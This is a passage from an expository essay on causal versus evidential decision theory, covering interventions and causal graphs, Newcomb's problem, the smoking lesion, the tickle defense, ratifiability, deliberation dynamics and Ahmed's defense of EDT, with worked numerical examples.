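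With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone instead produces a low flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. This is an intervention, since it overrides the flame's usual causes and leaves everything else working as before. We represent it by replacing the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1". When we solve the equations again, the meat is rare but the knob is still at 3.

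The effects of an intervention only follow the direction of the arrows. This method therefore rules out backtracking counterfactuals, such as "if the flame were low, the knob would have to be lower", without a ranking of possible worlds.

### From arrows to probabilities

To allow for uncertainty, the modeler adds an error term to each equation. It stands for every cause of the variable that the model leaves out, and it has a probability distribution. If the error terms are independent of one another, the variables satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its direct and indirect effects. Hot weather, for example, increases sales of both ice cream and sunscreen. High sunscreen sales are evidence of high ice cream sales only to someone who doesn't know the weather.

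Modelers use a test called d-separation to find all the independences that the condition implies. They trace every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. Evidence can travel along a path unless something blocks it:

- In a chain (X → Y → Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z), knowing Y blocks the path.
- In a collider (X → Y ← Z), not knowing Y blocks the path. Learning Y, or one of its effects, opens it.

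If what we know blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and neither gives us any further evidence about the other.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and learning about it can make those variables evidence about each other. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives the example of Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Normally, the state of one restaurant's food is no evidence about the other's. But if Fiona gets food poisoning, which is the collider here, and then learns that her lunch was fine, she should suspect her dinner.

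### Deleting the equation for the choice

In a simple graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character causes both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction causes the contents of the opaque box. Suppose her character determines her choice, and the predictor reads characters correctly 99% of the time. She thinks she is equally likely to have a one-boxing or a two-boxing character, so she is 50% confident that the million is in the opaque box.

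If she conditions on her choice, she keeps all the equations. One-boxing would show that she has a one-boxing character, so the box would be 99% likely to be full. If she two-boxed, it would be only 1% likely to be full. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

If she intervenes, she deletes the equation that connects her choice to her character and writes "choice = one box" in its place. With that arrow gone, her choice is no evidence about her character, which remains equally likely to be of either kind. Pearl writes the resulting probability with a "do":

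- P(full | do(one box)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The same sum gives 0.5 for do(both boxes). One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the ranking reverses.

These figures match those from Gibbard and Harper's formula, but here they come from a general procedure. By the Markov condition, the probability of any full assignment of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the variables that matter here, the product is P(character) × P(choice | character) × P(prediction | character) × P(contents | prediction). To intervene on the choice, we remove the factor P(choice | character), set the choice to the value we want, and leave the other factors unchanged. A causal theorist can then use P(S | do(A)) as the value of P(S // A), and Sjölander's E(U(a)) is an expectation of this kind.

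The encyclopedia entry applies the procedure to a case with less even odds. On 20% of days, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on her way to work and likely to get a migraine. Each has a probability of 90% on days when she has the deficiency and 10% on other days. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20.

| | Migraine, conditioning | Expected utility | Migraine, intervening | Expected utility |
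|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 65% | −12 | 26% | −4.2 |
| No banana | 12% | −2.4 | 26% | −5.2 |

The 26% is her overall chance of a migraine on any given day. Eating a banana doesn't change it, so she may as well enjoy one.

### Can both camps use the same rule?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), drew a surprising conclusion from this machinery. They proposed that causal and evidential reasoners can both use the evidential formula, as long as they are clear about which event they are conditioning on. An agent can condition on the act, or she can condition on an intervention that brings the act about. In Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, they are quoted as holding that the dispute

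 "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". It turns on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides.

We can add a decision variable to the Newcomb graph that sets the choice and has no causes in the graph. The only path from this decision to the box's contents is decision → choice ← character → prediction → contents. The choice is a collider on that path, and the agent does not yet know her choice while she is deliberating, so the path stays closed. If she conditions on the decision, she learns nothing about the box's contents, and two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000. If she instead thinks her choosing is itself a product of her character, she has no such decision to condition on, so she conditions on the choice, and one-boxing comes out ahead.

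If Glymour and Meek are right, the line between causal and acausal reasoning is a matter of fact about the causes of decisions. The encyclopedia entry similarly argues that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she will believe that the arrow from the deficiency to the banana is missing in her own case, so EDT and CDT will agree. Eells's earlier argument for the same agreement relies on the agent's knowledge of her own inclinations.

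But a participant in Newcomb's problem has good reason to think that she is not intervening. The predictor is right about 99% of people, and nothing suggests that she is an exception. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how an interventionist could respond. On this view, a choice is genuine only if no other factor in the graph causes it, and the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. So the participant should admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice, and then choose on the assumption that she is.

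This makes the verdict depend on a possibility that the participant thinks unlikely. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that in some versions of Newcomb's problem the participant is certain that she cannot intervene, and in others she is unsure whether she can, but that she faces a real decision in all of them. Stern concludes that neither CDT nor EDT gives the rational answer in every case.

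### When an intervention is evidence

The shared rule favors two-boxing only if an intervention is never evidence about anything it does not cause. Stern finds two gaps in the argument for this.

One gap arises when the agent already has evidence about an effect of her choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she start smoking?

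Her choice does not affect the baby's genes. But low birth weight is a collider between smoking and the condition, and the oracle has told her that the baby will have it. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, that smoking and the condition each always cause low birth weight, and that nothing else does. Given what the oracle said, the probability of the condition is 10% if she intervenes to smoke and 100% if she intervenes not to. An agent who conditions on interventions will therefore start smoking to get good news about something she cannot affect, which is the kind of reasoning CDT was supposed to exclude.

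Stern gives reasons to care about such cases, even though oracles are far-fetched. People who trust psychics believe they have this kind of evidence, and they need advice too. A doctor or policymaker may also have to combine a statistical model with a fact about a particular case, when the model represents that fact only as a later effect.

Christopher Hitchcock had already used graphs to handle an easier case, which Stern describes. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a would-be smoker that his lungs will blacken. The state of his lungs lies on the only path from smoking to cancer, so knowing it blocks the path, and he may as well smoke. He has to suppose the intervention first and then add what the oracle said. If he reversed the order, he would be treating the oracle's statement as a report of what happens when he does not intervene.

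Stern then adds a gene that blackens the lungs but protects against cancer. Blackened lungs are now a collider between smoking and the gene, so refraining from smoking becomes evidence of having the gene, and Hitchcock's method gives the smoker a reason to abstain. In the paper on exotic choice, Stern proposes that the smoker update as if something had intervened to blacken his lungs, independently of his genes and his choice. This restores the causal verdict, but the smoker no longer conditions on exactly what he learned. Stern admits that this could start a new argument against CDT.

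The other gap can arise without oracles. A woman in New Orleans is certain that the rain there has no causal connection with the air quality in Shanghai. Two meteorologists have given her forecasts for both. The pessimist puts the chances of rain and bad air at 0.8 each, the optimist puts them at 0.4 each, and both treat the two events as independent. She knows that one of the meteorologists has the chances right but has no idea which, so she is 60% confident that the air in Shanghai is bad.

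Then she sees rain outside her window. Rain was twice as likely on the pessimist's forecast, so she should now be two-thirds confident in the pessimist. Her confidence in bad air should rise to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 67%. The rain gives her evidence about Shanghai's air, though she is sure that neither causes the other and that they have no common cause. Her beliefs therefore violate the Markov condition, even if the chances on each forecast satisfy it.

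Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates this with an agent who divides her confidence equally between two hypotheses. On one, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Intervening to smoke and getting cancer are independent on each hypothesis. She starts out 50% confident that she will get cancer. But intervening to smoke would make her 90% confident in the first hypothesis, which would raise her confidence in cancer to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Glymour and Meek's rule therefore gives her a reason not to smoke, even though she knows that smoking is harmless.

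Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu suggest that an agent in this position should keep the hypotheses apart, as a set of probability distributions, instead of averaging them. Stern replies that averaging is sometimes clearly reasonable. If you are 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it has two heads, you can be 75% confident that it will land heads.

### Restricting the chances of choices

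Stern's repair starts from a fact about averages. Suppose that on every hypothesis the agent takes seriously, the act A is independent of the state S and has the same chance c. If w is her confidence in a hypothesis and Ch gives the chances on it, then:

- P(A & S) = Σ w × Ch(A) × Ch(S) = c × Σ w × Ch(S) = P(A) × P(S)

So A and S are independent in her beliefs too. If both of Schwarz's hypotheses had given smoking a chance of 0.5, smoking would not have been evidence for either, and her confidence in cancer would have stayed at 50%.

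Stern considers two principles that would guarantee this. Under Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option, whatever those chances are. Under Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, so that nothing inclines her toward any of them. Chance Transparency solves the problem raised by the meteorologists but not the one raised by the oracle. The pregnant woman could know exactly how likely she is to smoke and still get evidence about her baby's genes from smoking.

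Indifference closes both gaps. The news about the baby's weight raises the woman's chance of smoking to more than one half, so under Indifference she no longer has a genuine choice.

This is hard to accept, because an honest shopkeeper is far more likely to give the right change than to cheat, and few people would say that she therefore doesn't really choose to be honest. Stern does not insist that Indifference is true and is happy for critics to call it naive. Stern says that if it is false, this may be the start of an argument against the causal verdicts from within the interventionist approach.

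In the earlier paper *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Stern avoided the meteorologist problem in another way, by treating each causal model as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The agent works out the value of an act within each model K and then averages over the models:

- U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(S | do(A) & K) × u(A & S)]

As in Skyrms's formula, the weights do not depend on the act, so Schwarz's smoker would use 50% for cancer whether or not she smoked. Stern also wanted to answer Joyce's complaint that Lewis's theory does not apply to the simplified descriptions of a decision that people actually use. A causal model with a few variables is such a description. But an agent who uses this formula has given up the evidential rule, so the two camps no longer agree on what to maximize.

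### Who does the intervening?

Glymour and Meek's proposal also requires an intervention for the agent to condition on, and Schwarz objects that there may not be one. In the Newcomb graph above, character fully determines the choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because she reads character imperfectly. The choice then has no error term, so nothing outside the graph can set it. To intervene, the agent would have to be free to act independently of all the causes that in fact determine her choice. Philosophers disagree about whether such freedom makes sense, and almost nobody thinks that robots have it. But robots face decisions too, and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots.

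Now suppose the choice does have an outside cause. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box, whatever her character. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of the choice's other causes. But she has no control over them, and they do not respond to her beliefs or desires, so if she conditions on them, she is evaluating a muscle spasm rather than a decision to take one box.

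In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) gives an everyday reason to doubt that actions are interventions. Rich parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and household wealth also improves children's exam results. So a parent's choice of school is correlated with another cause of the results. If choices were generally interventions, researchers could measure the effects of schools by comparing their pupils' results, without accounting for wealth.

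An interventionist can answer all of these objections by treating do(A) as an instruction to delete an equation, without claiming that any event in the world corresponds to it. We can delete an equation on paper, as we did in the $501,000 calculation, even if the choice has no outside cause. But the agent is then no longer simply conditioning on a possible event. The encyclopedia entry calls Pearl's notation misleading because do(A) is not an event in the original probability space. Stern says that using it means supposing a hypothetical act, which is closer to imaging than to evidential decision theory.

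In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the contrary thesis that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Even if that is right, an evidential reasoner can ask why she should use those probabilities rather than the ones conditional on her act. So Glymour and Meek's reconciliation faces a dilemma. If interventions are events, the two camps can share a rule, but the event may not exist or may be something like a spasm. If interventions are deletions, they are always available, but the camps disagree about the rule.

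Papineau shows how to calculate an act's effect on the probability of an outcome without mentioning interventions. For each setting of the outcome's other causes, we compare how likely the outcome is with the act and without it. We then average the differences, weighting each by the probability of that setting. In Cheryl's case, the probability of a migraine is 90% with the deficiency and 10% without it, whether or not she eats a banana. So the average difference is zero, and her chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% either way.

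This works for Cheryl because she sometimes eats bananas when she doesn't have the deficiency and sometimes skips them when she does. If character fully determines choice in Newcomb's problem, nobody with a one-boxing character ever takes both boxes, so there are no such cases to compare. The causal calculation then relies on the assumption that the other equations would still hold for a combination of character and choice that never occurs.

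Schwarz at first thought that causal theorists could do without interventions by averaging over two causal models, one in which the box is certainly full and one in which it is certainly empty, as Skyrms and Lewis did. He withdrew this suggestion in a later post, *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. If the box is certainly full, the prediction makes no difference to the probability of its contents, so the arrow between them is unnecessary. The Minimality Condition, a standard axiom of causal modeling, forbids unnecessary arrows. Schwarz now doubts that causal models can play the role of dependency hypotheses, and thinks that even Stern's 2017 theory would have agents act on mere correlations in Newcomb's problem. This last criticism assumes that an intervention has to be an actual outside cause of the choice. If intervening instead means deleting the arrows into the choice, a single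 model is enough to favor two-boxing.

### What the arrows presuppose

Deleting arrows is an exact operation, but it gives the effect of a choice only if the graph's arrows represent causal relations. Explaining what the arrows mean in terms of interventions would be circular. An intervention must change one variable without disturbing the others except through that variable's effects, and this condition already relies on the notion of an effect. This is why Woodward takes causal relations as given.

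Papineau makes a more ambitious proposal, which uses independence to define the direction of causation. Suppose that a person's blood pressure Y depends on her weight X and on other factors U, called the error term, so that Y = X + U, and that X and U are independent. The equation X = Y − U is equally true, so we cannot tell from the algebra alone which variable is the cause. But if we treat blood pressure as the cause of weight, the error term is no longer independent of the supposed cause, because U affects blood pressure. On Papineau's proposal, X causes Y if X comes before Y in an ordering of deterministic laws whose error terms are all independent.

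If this works, we can determine which way the arrows point without using the word "cause". Papineau concedes that some contrived orderings pass the test but run against the real direction of causation. He would exclude them with further requirements, such as that the laws be genuine laws. The proposal also wouldn't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem, because an evidential reasoner can agree that character causes choice and still ask why she should delete that arrow when she deliberates.

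The statistician Philip Dawid avoids both counterfactuals and structural equations. According to *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey of the main frameworks, Dawid defines causality through conditional independence among decisions, observations and consequences. This keeps causal reasoning within what we can observe. But it starts from decisions, and one-boxers and two-boxers dispute whether a decision should count as independent of the predictor's forecast.

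Statistics alone often don't determine a graph. If X and Z are correlated but independent given Y, the arrows could be X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z or X ← Y → Z. In Newcomb's problem, a record of past choices and box contents fits a graph in which the choice causes the contents just as well as one in which character causes both. P(full | do(one box)) is 0.99 in the first graph and 0.5 in the second, so an agent who uses the do-operator could take one box or two, depending on which graph she accepts.

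Pearl proved that only one causal graph fits the probabilities when the time order of the variables is known, provided that only earlier variables can cause later ones, no common causes are missing, every combination of values has a nonzero probability, and the Markov and Minimality conditions hold. This assumes that influence never runs backward in time. The nonzero probability condition also fails if character fully determines choice, because some combinations of values then have zero probability. Papineau points out that correlations with further variables could always decide between the candidate graphs, but adds that nothing guarantees that such correlations exist.

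A graph can also contain an arrow that doesn't show up as a correlation. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. If the two influences exactly balanced, women who took the pill would get clots as often as other women, and P(clot | do(pill)) would equal P(clot | do(no pill)). The graph would then contain more causal information than a woman deciding whether to take the pill needs, since she could ignore both arrows as far as clots are concerned.

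The choice of variables also matters. Suppose we record character only as "one-boxer" or "two-boxer", but the predictor picks up finer details that also affect the choice. The coarse variable will not screen off the choice from the prediction, and the graph will violate the Markov condition even though all its arrows are correct. Overlapping variables cause a similar problem. If one total is rent plus food and another is food plus travel, the totals will be correlated though neither causes the other. Functional decision theorists think two copies of one program are similarly related, and they add a variable for the computation that both copies run.

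Papineau notes that when we choose a model for a situation, we also decide to treat everything outside it as a fixed background. Philosophers disagree about how much anything besides convenience constrains that decision. So if a two-boxer leaves the agent's character out of the graph and a one-boxer includes it, they may already disagree about the model before they consider how to choose.

Quantum mechanics challenges the Markov condition. Physicists can prepare two particles so that, if they measure the spin of both in the same direction, one result is always up and the other down. The measurements can be so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time, so neither result seems to cause the other. The natural explanation would be a common cause at the source of the particles, which should screen off the results from each other. John Bell showed that, according to quantum theory,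 no state of the source could do this for the full pattern of correlations, and Alain Aspect's experiments in the early 1980s confirmed the theory's predictions.

Daniel Hausman responds by exempting such correlations from the Markov condition. Stern mentions that one could instead keep the condition and give up Faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the Markov condition requires it. Papineau thinks ordinary causal inference is safe, because entangled particles usually interact with their surroundings before anyone measures them, and this destroys the pattern. A decision about smoking or schools is therefore unlikely to depend on how we resolve the problem. But anyone who defines causal influence through the Markov condition must either exclude these measurements from the definition or say which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

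## Can evidential reasoning do without causal knowledge?

An agent has to know that an arrow is in a causal graph to delete it. Defenders of EDT hope to avoid this requirement. Many say that an agent who considers all her evidence will make the sensible decision about smoking using ordinary conditional probabilities, without giving causes a special role.

We can test this by adding numbers to the smoking lesion example. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. As before, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of everyone else does, whether or not they smoke.

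| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 400 | 396 | 100 | 99 |
| No lesion | 100 | 1 | 400 | 4 |
| Everyone | 500 | 397 (79.4%) | 500 | 103 (20.6%) |

With the same stakes as before, an agent who uses the bottom row will abstain:

- Smoke: $1,000 + 0.206 × $1,000,000 = $207,000
- Abstain: 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

Within each of the other rows, the correlation disappears because the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. If she has the lesion, smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining is worth $10,000. If she doesn't, smoking is worth $991,000 and abstaining is worth $990,000.

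But she doesn't know which row she is in. If she weights the rows by how likely the lesion is given each act (80% if she smokes, 20% if she abstains), she gets the values in the bottom row again. If she uses 50% for both acts, smoking has the higher expected value, $501,000 to $500,000, but then she is using Skyrms's and Lewis's causal formula.

She also needs a reason to hold the lesion fixed rather than something else. Suppose smoking did cause cancer, by leaving tar in the lungs. Tar would then screen off smoking from cancer too, and an agent who held it fixed would conclude that smoking was harmless. The lesion is the right thing to hold fixed because it causes smoking rather than resulting from it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, uses the name "sophisticated EDT" for versions of the theory that in effect condition on common causes, and argues that they imitate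 CDT. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT that does this explicitly, by holding fixed features that are correlated with the act but causally independent of it.

### The tickle defense

An agent doesn't need to choose what to hold fixed if she already knows something that removes the correlation. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge, which 90% of people with the lesion feel and 10% of the others. To fit the table, seven-eighths of the people with the urge must smoke, and one-eighth of those without it. An agent who feels the urge conditions on it simply because it is part of her evidence. She is then 90% likely to have the lesion, so she is 89.2% likely to get cancer whether she smokes or not. Smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining $108,000.

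Philosophers call such a sign a tickle. A lesion might not produce one, so Ellery Eells proposed that a reflective agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes a passage in which Eells assumes that a common cause can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option. Eells also assumes that she believes this. Then, if she knows what she believes and wants, her smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. By the same reasoning, whatever makes her predictable in Newcomb's problem works through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and she should take both boxes.

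Eells's agent has a causal belief about how the lesion leads people to smoke. An evidentialist can accept this, because the belief affects the agent's decision only by changing her probabilities, as any other belief might. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) later defended EDT without assuming that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. They concluded that the theory's assumptions are about rational deliberation, not the nature of causality.

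Lewis accepted that the defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who can't tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices also depend on other things. Paul Horwich added that someone can know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. If she isn't sure that she maximizes expected utility, her choice may still give her evidence of something the predictor knew.

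Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is demanding too, since it requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. This answers the complaint that the tickle defense asks too much of people, but the two theories still disagree about what people should do when they don't meet those demands. A causal reasoner who misjudges her own desires still takes both boxes, while an evidential reasoner in the same position may take one.

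### Deciding before acting

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, tried to reach the causal answer by separating the decision from the act. He called a decision ratifiable if the act it selects is best according to the probabilities the agent would have after making that decision. If she has decided to take one box, she should be 99% confident that it is full. If her confidence stays the same whichever act she then performs, taking both boxes would be worth $991,000 and taking one $990,000, so her decision isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she should be 1% confident that the box is full. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one $10,000, so this decision is ratifiable.

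The calculation assumes that the predictor foresaw her decision but not any last-second slip between decision and act. If the predictor foresees slips as well, the answer reverses, and one-boxing is the only ratifiable decision. If she has decided to take one box, she should think that slipping and taking both would mean an empty box, so she has no reason to prefer taking both. If she has decided to take both, she should think that slipping and taking only one would mean a million dollars, so she has reason to prefer taking one.

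The rule can also fail to give any advice. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man must be in Damascus or Aleppo at midnight, and he will die if Death is in the same city. Death is good at predicting where he will be. Whichever city he decides on, his decision is evidence that he would be safer in the other, so neither decision is ratifiable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. Joyce argues that the motivation for the rule is causal, so a theory that relied on it would not be purely evidential even if it always gave the right answer.

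### Thinking it through

Jeffrey also suggested that an agent should act on the probabilities she has at the end of deliberation, when she can no longer learn anything from her choice. Brian Skyrms asked whether an evidential reasoner would ever reach that point. If she thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, the probability of a full box starts out 0.98 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. As we saw, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only while this gap is above 0.001.

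Skyrms assumed that an agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently looks better, and that the gap shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either choice, because by then she knows her own mind. Let q be her probability of taking both boxes, and suppose that the gap is 3.92 × q × (1 − q). When she is undecided, the gap is 0.98 and one-boxing looks better, so q falls and the gap falls with it. When q reaches about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001 and the two options are tied. If she became any surer of one-boxing, two-boxing would look better and she would drift back. So she stops there, about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain to take both only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will.

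Eells answered with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this adds preferences that aren't part of EDT, and instead changes Skyrms's second assumption. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move toward each other throughout deliberation, however sure the agent is of her choice. They keep moving even when the options are tied, because a remaining correlation means she still has something to learn about herself.

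This removes the obstacle. An undecided agent may lean toward one box at first, but the gap keeps shrinking. Once it drops below 0.001, she starts to lean toward taking both boxes and eventually becomes certain that she will. In the simplest version of the model, she ends up 50% confident that the opaque box is full. In a more general version, she can end up certain that it is empty. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends the framework to unstable decisions like the Damascus case.

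The result assumes that reflection closes the gap. Huttegger says that it may not if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Suppose that a brain scan shows the predictor a quirk that she can't discover by introspection. After thinking as hard as she can, she still considers the opaque box 52% likely to be full if she takes one box and 48% likely if she takes both. One-boxing is then worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000. Introspection has removed almost all of the original gap, but four percentage points remain, and two-boxing is worth more only if the gap is below a tenth of a percentage point.

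Huttegger says such an agent lacks integrity, meaning that she doesn't believe her choice depends only on her probabilities, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. She is partly an observer of her own behavior. He considers this position peculiar but not irrational. It may not be rare, because few people could be sure that nothing hidden affects their choices, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time would give them a reason to suspect that something does. If it isn't rare, the reconciliation fails for many of the people Newcomb's problem is about.

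### Can you predict your own choice?

In all these models, the agent has a probability for her own act. Isaac Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), uses bets to argue that deliberation rules such probabilities out. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you choose tea. At any price below $10, you could take the bet, choose tea, and be sure of a profit. The fair price is therefore $10, which would mean you are certain that you will choose tea. But Levi holds that someone who is still deliberating must regard every option as a serious possibility. If you are certain that you will choose tea, coffee isn't an option for you, and there is nothing left for the rules of rational choice to exclude.

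Levi says the argument assumes that your fair betting rate is your degree of belief. Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject this assumption for bets on one's own acts. Being offered a bet that you will choose tea gives you a new reason to choose it, so the bet can't measure how likely you were to choose tea anyway. Joyce thinks this makes the probability hard to measure but not incoherent.

Joyce also uses these probabilities to describe how an agent decides. As she learns more about her options, her confidence that she will decide on one of them rises or falls, and she has decided when she becomes certain. On most subjects, forming beliefs this way would be wishful thinking. But her belief that she will decide on tea helps to make itself true, so it supplies its own evidence. Joyce agrees with Levi that an agent must never treat the likelihood that she will do something as a reason to do it.

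Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare Frank Ramsey's account of degrees of belief with Joyce's and think the disagreement is mostly about words. Joyce treats an intention as involving a belief about what one will do, while Ramsey treats it as something other than a belief. Both allow an agent to disregard her past behavior when she makes up her mind.

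EDT can survive even if Levi is right. Ramsey thought that someone could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any in the second, so an evidentialist can treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from the probabilities of acts. Levi accepts theories of this kind. He objects that Newcomb's problem specifies how likely each choice is given the prediction, whereas EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. Deriving the second from the first requires the probability of each prediction, and together these figures imply a probability for the agent's act. For example, suppose that people do what the predictor expects 99% of the time, but that only one prediction in 1,000 is of one-boxing. The opaque box is then only about 9% likely to be full if the agent takes one box. But we can describe a version of the problem that directly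 gives the probability of the prediction given the choice, as the evidential calculation assumed.

Joyce's view also leaves open whether a choice is evidence about the past. If an agent is free to raise her confidence in one-boxing from 30% to 70%, and the conditional probabilities stay at 99% and 1%, her confidence that the box is full rises from 30.4% to 69.6%, even though all she has learned is what she is inclined to do. Jeffrey came to think that agents who believe in such correlations can't see themselves as choosing freely, so Newcomb problems aren't real decisions. Joyce (2007) replies in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs the earlier correlations. On this view, the problems are real decisions and therefore counterexamples to EDT, though calling them counterexamples still assumes that two-boxing is the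 right answer.

### When the best act is to do nothing

Vassend argues that EDT also has trouble with cases that don't involve predictors or lesions. Suppose your computer sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work and tampering will make it less likely. Vassend thinks a decision theory should be able to represent both reasons, and that EDT cannot.

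Suppose a machine has two parts, each with two settings, and works only when the settings match. The first part is equally likely to be in either setting, and the second tracks it correctly 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. You could leave the machine alone and go to the movies, or you could force the second part into either setting, in which case it would match the first only half the time.

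For a causal reasoner who uses interventions, 90% is the probability that the machine will work if undisturbed. Going to the movies leaves it at 90%, and forcing a setting cuts it to 50%. An evidential reasoner has one set of probabilities, in which her overall confidence that the machine will work is a weighted average over what she might do. If she is 20% likely to interfere, that average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Going to the movies then raises the probability from 82% to 90%, although it has no effect on the machine. More generally, if every way of interfering lowers the probability of success below her overall confidence, leaving the machine alone must raise it.

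Vassend presents this as a proof that the two reasons contradict each other under EDT. Both can hold, though, if the agent gives interfering zero probability, because her overall confidence is then 90%, the same as her confidence if she leaves the machine alone. But someone certain that she won't interfere has arguably stopped deliberating, so the result still covers the cases that matter.

Even so, EDT gives the right advice here, since 90% is more than 50%. Vassend accepts that an evidentialist can call leaving the computer alone good news, but thinks this has a drawback. If your computer has malfunctioned about one week in three, you would naturally be two-thirds confident that it will work next week. On EDT, you can't simply take this figure from experience, because your confidence also has to reflect the chance that you will tamper with the computer.

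The drawback seems small. The record comes from weeks in which you left the computer alone, so it supports a probability of two-thirds conditional on your leaving it alone again. If you might take it apart tonight, you should be less confident than that. Vassend is right that EDT cannot represent the machine apart from your choices, but an evidential reasoner can compare the two options without doing so.

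More importantly, Vassend replies to evidentialists who say that the source of their probabilities doesn't matter. If they could use any probabilities they liked, someone deciding whether to smoke could set P(cancer | smoke) to the causal probability, P(cancer | do(smoke)), which is 50% in the example above, and do the same for abstaining. The evidential formula would then favor smoking by $1,000 without any mention of tickles. EDT could copy every causal verdict this way, and the two theories would differ only in name. The same problem arises when evidentialists add the agent's act to a causal graph, as Glymour and Meek did, and choose the probabilities to match the effects of interventions.

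So EDT is a real alternative to CDT only if something limits which probabilities an agent may use, and the obvious limit is her evidence. If 79.4% of smokers and 20.6% of non-smokers get cancer, and she knows nothing else that distinguishes her from them, she can't use 50% for both acts just because she has deleted an arrow from her causal graph. This limit keeps EDT distinct from CDT, but it also means that EDT sometimes advises her to give up a harmless pleasure.

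### Ahmed's defense

Arif Ahmed defends EDT without trying to make it always agree with CDT. In *Evidence, decision and causality*, Ahmed (2014) examines cases from economic theory, quantum mechanics and philosophy in which causal knowledge seems to make a practical difference, and argues against the causal theory. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) says that we should think about what our decisions reveal instead of what they cause, and that we will make better decisions if we do.

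The best way to argue for this view is to challenge causal theorists to show why some of an agent's evidence must not affect her choice. Everyone agrees that she should use all of it to work out what will happen, so causal theorists should be able to show that their extra rule helps. In ordinary medical cases the rule seems unnecessary, because she usually knows enough about her urges and reasons to remove the misleading correlation. If a correlation remains after she accounts for everything she can find out about herself, people who are just like her, as far as she can tell, do better when they choose as EDT recommends, and she has no evidence that she is an exception.

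EDT is also conceptually simpler than CDT, because its rule doesn't require an account of what causation is. Schwarz, who defends CDT, agrees and counts this in EDT's favor. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* holds that Newcomb cases support CDT but that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and proposes a new theory to handle both. Ahmed also raises objections to CDT that involve sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these rest on a controversial principle, since an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her.

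Causal knowledge is still useful to an evidential reasoner. Someone offered a drug that nobody has ever taken has no record of outcomes to consult, so she has to estimate her chances from what she knows about how the drug works. EDT allows this, because knowledge of causes is evidence like any other. But under EDT, once she has her probabilities, she doesn't need to ask whether the connection between her act and the outcome is causal.

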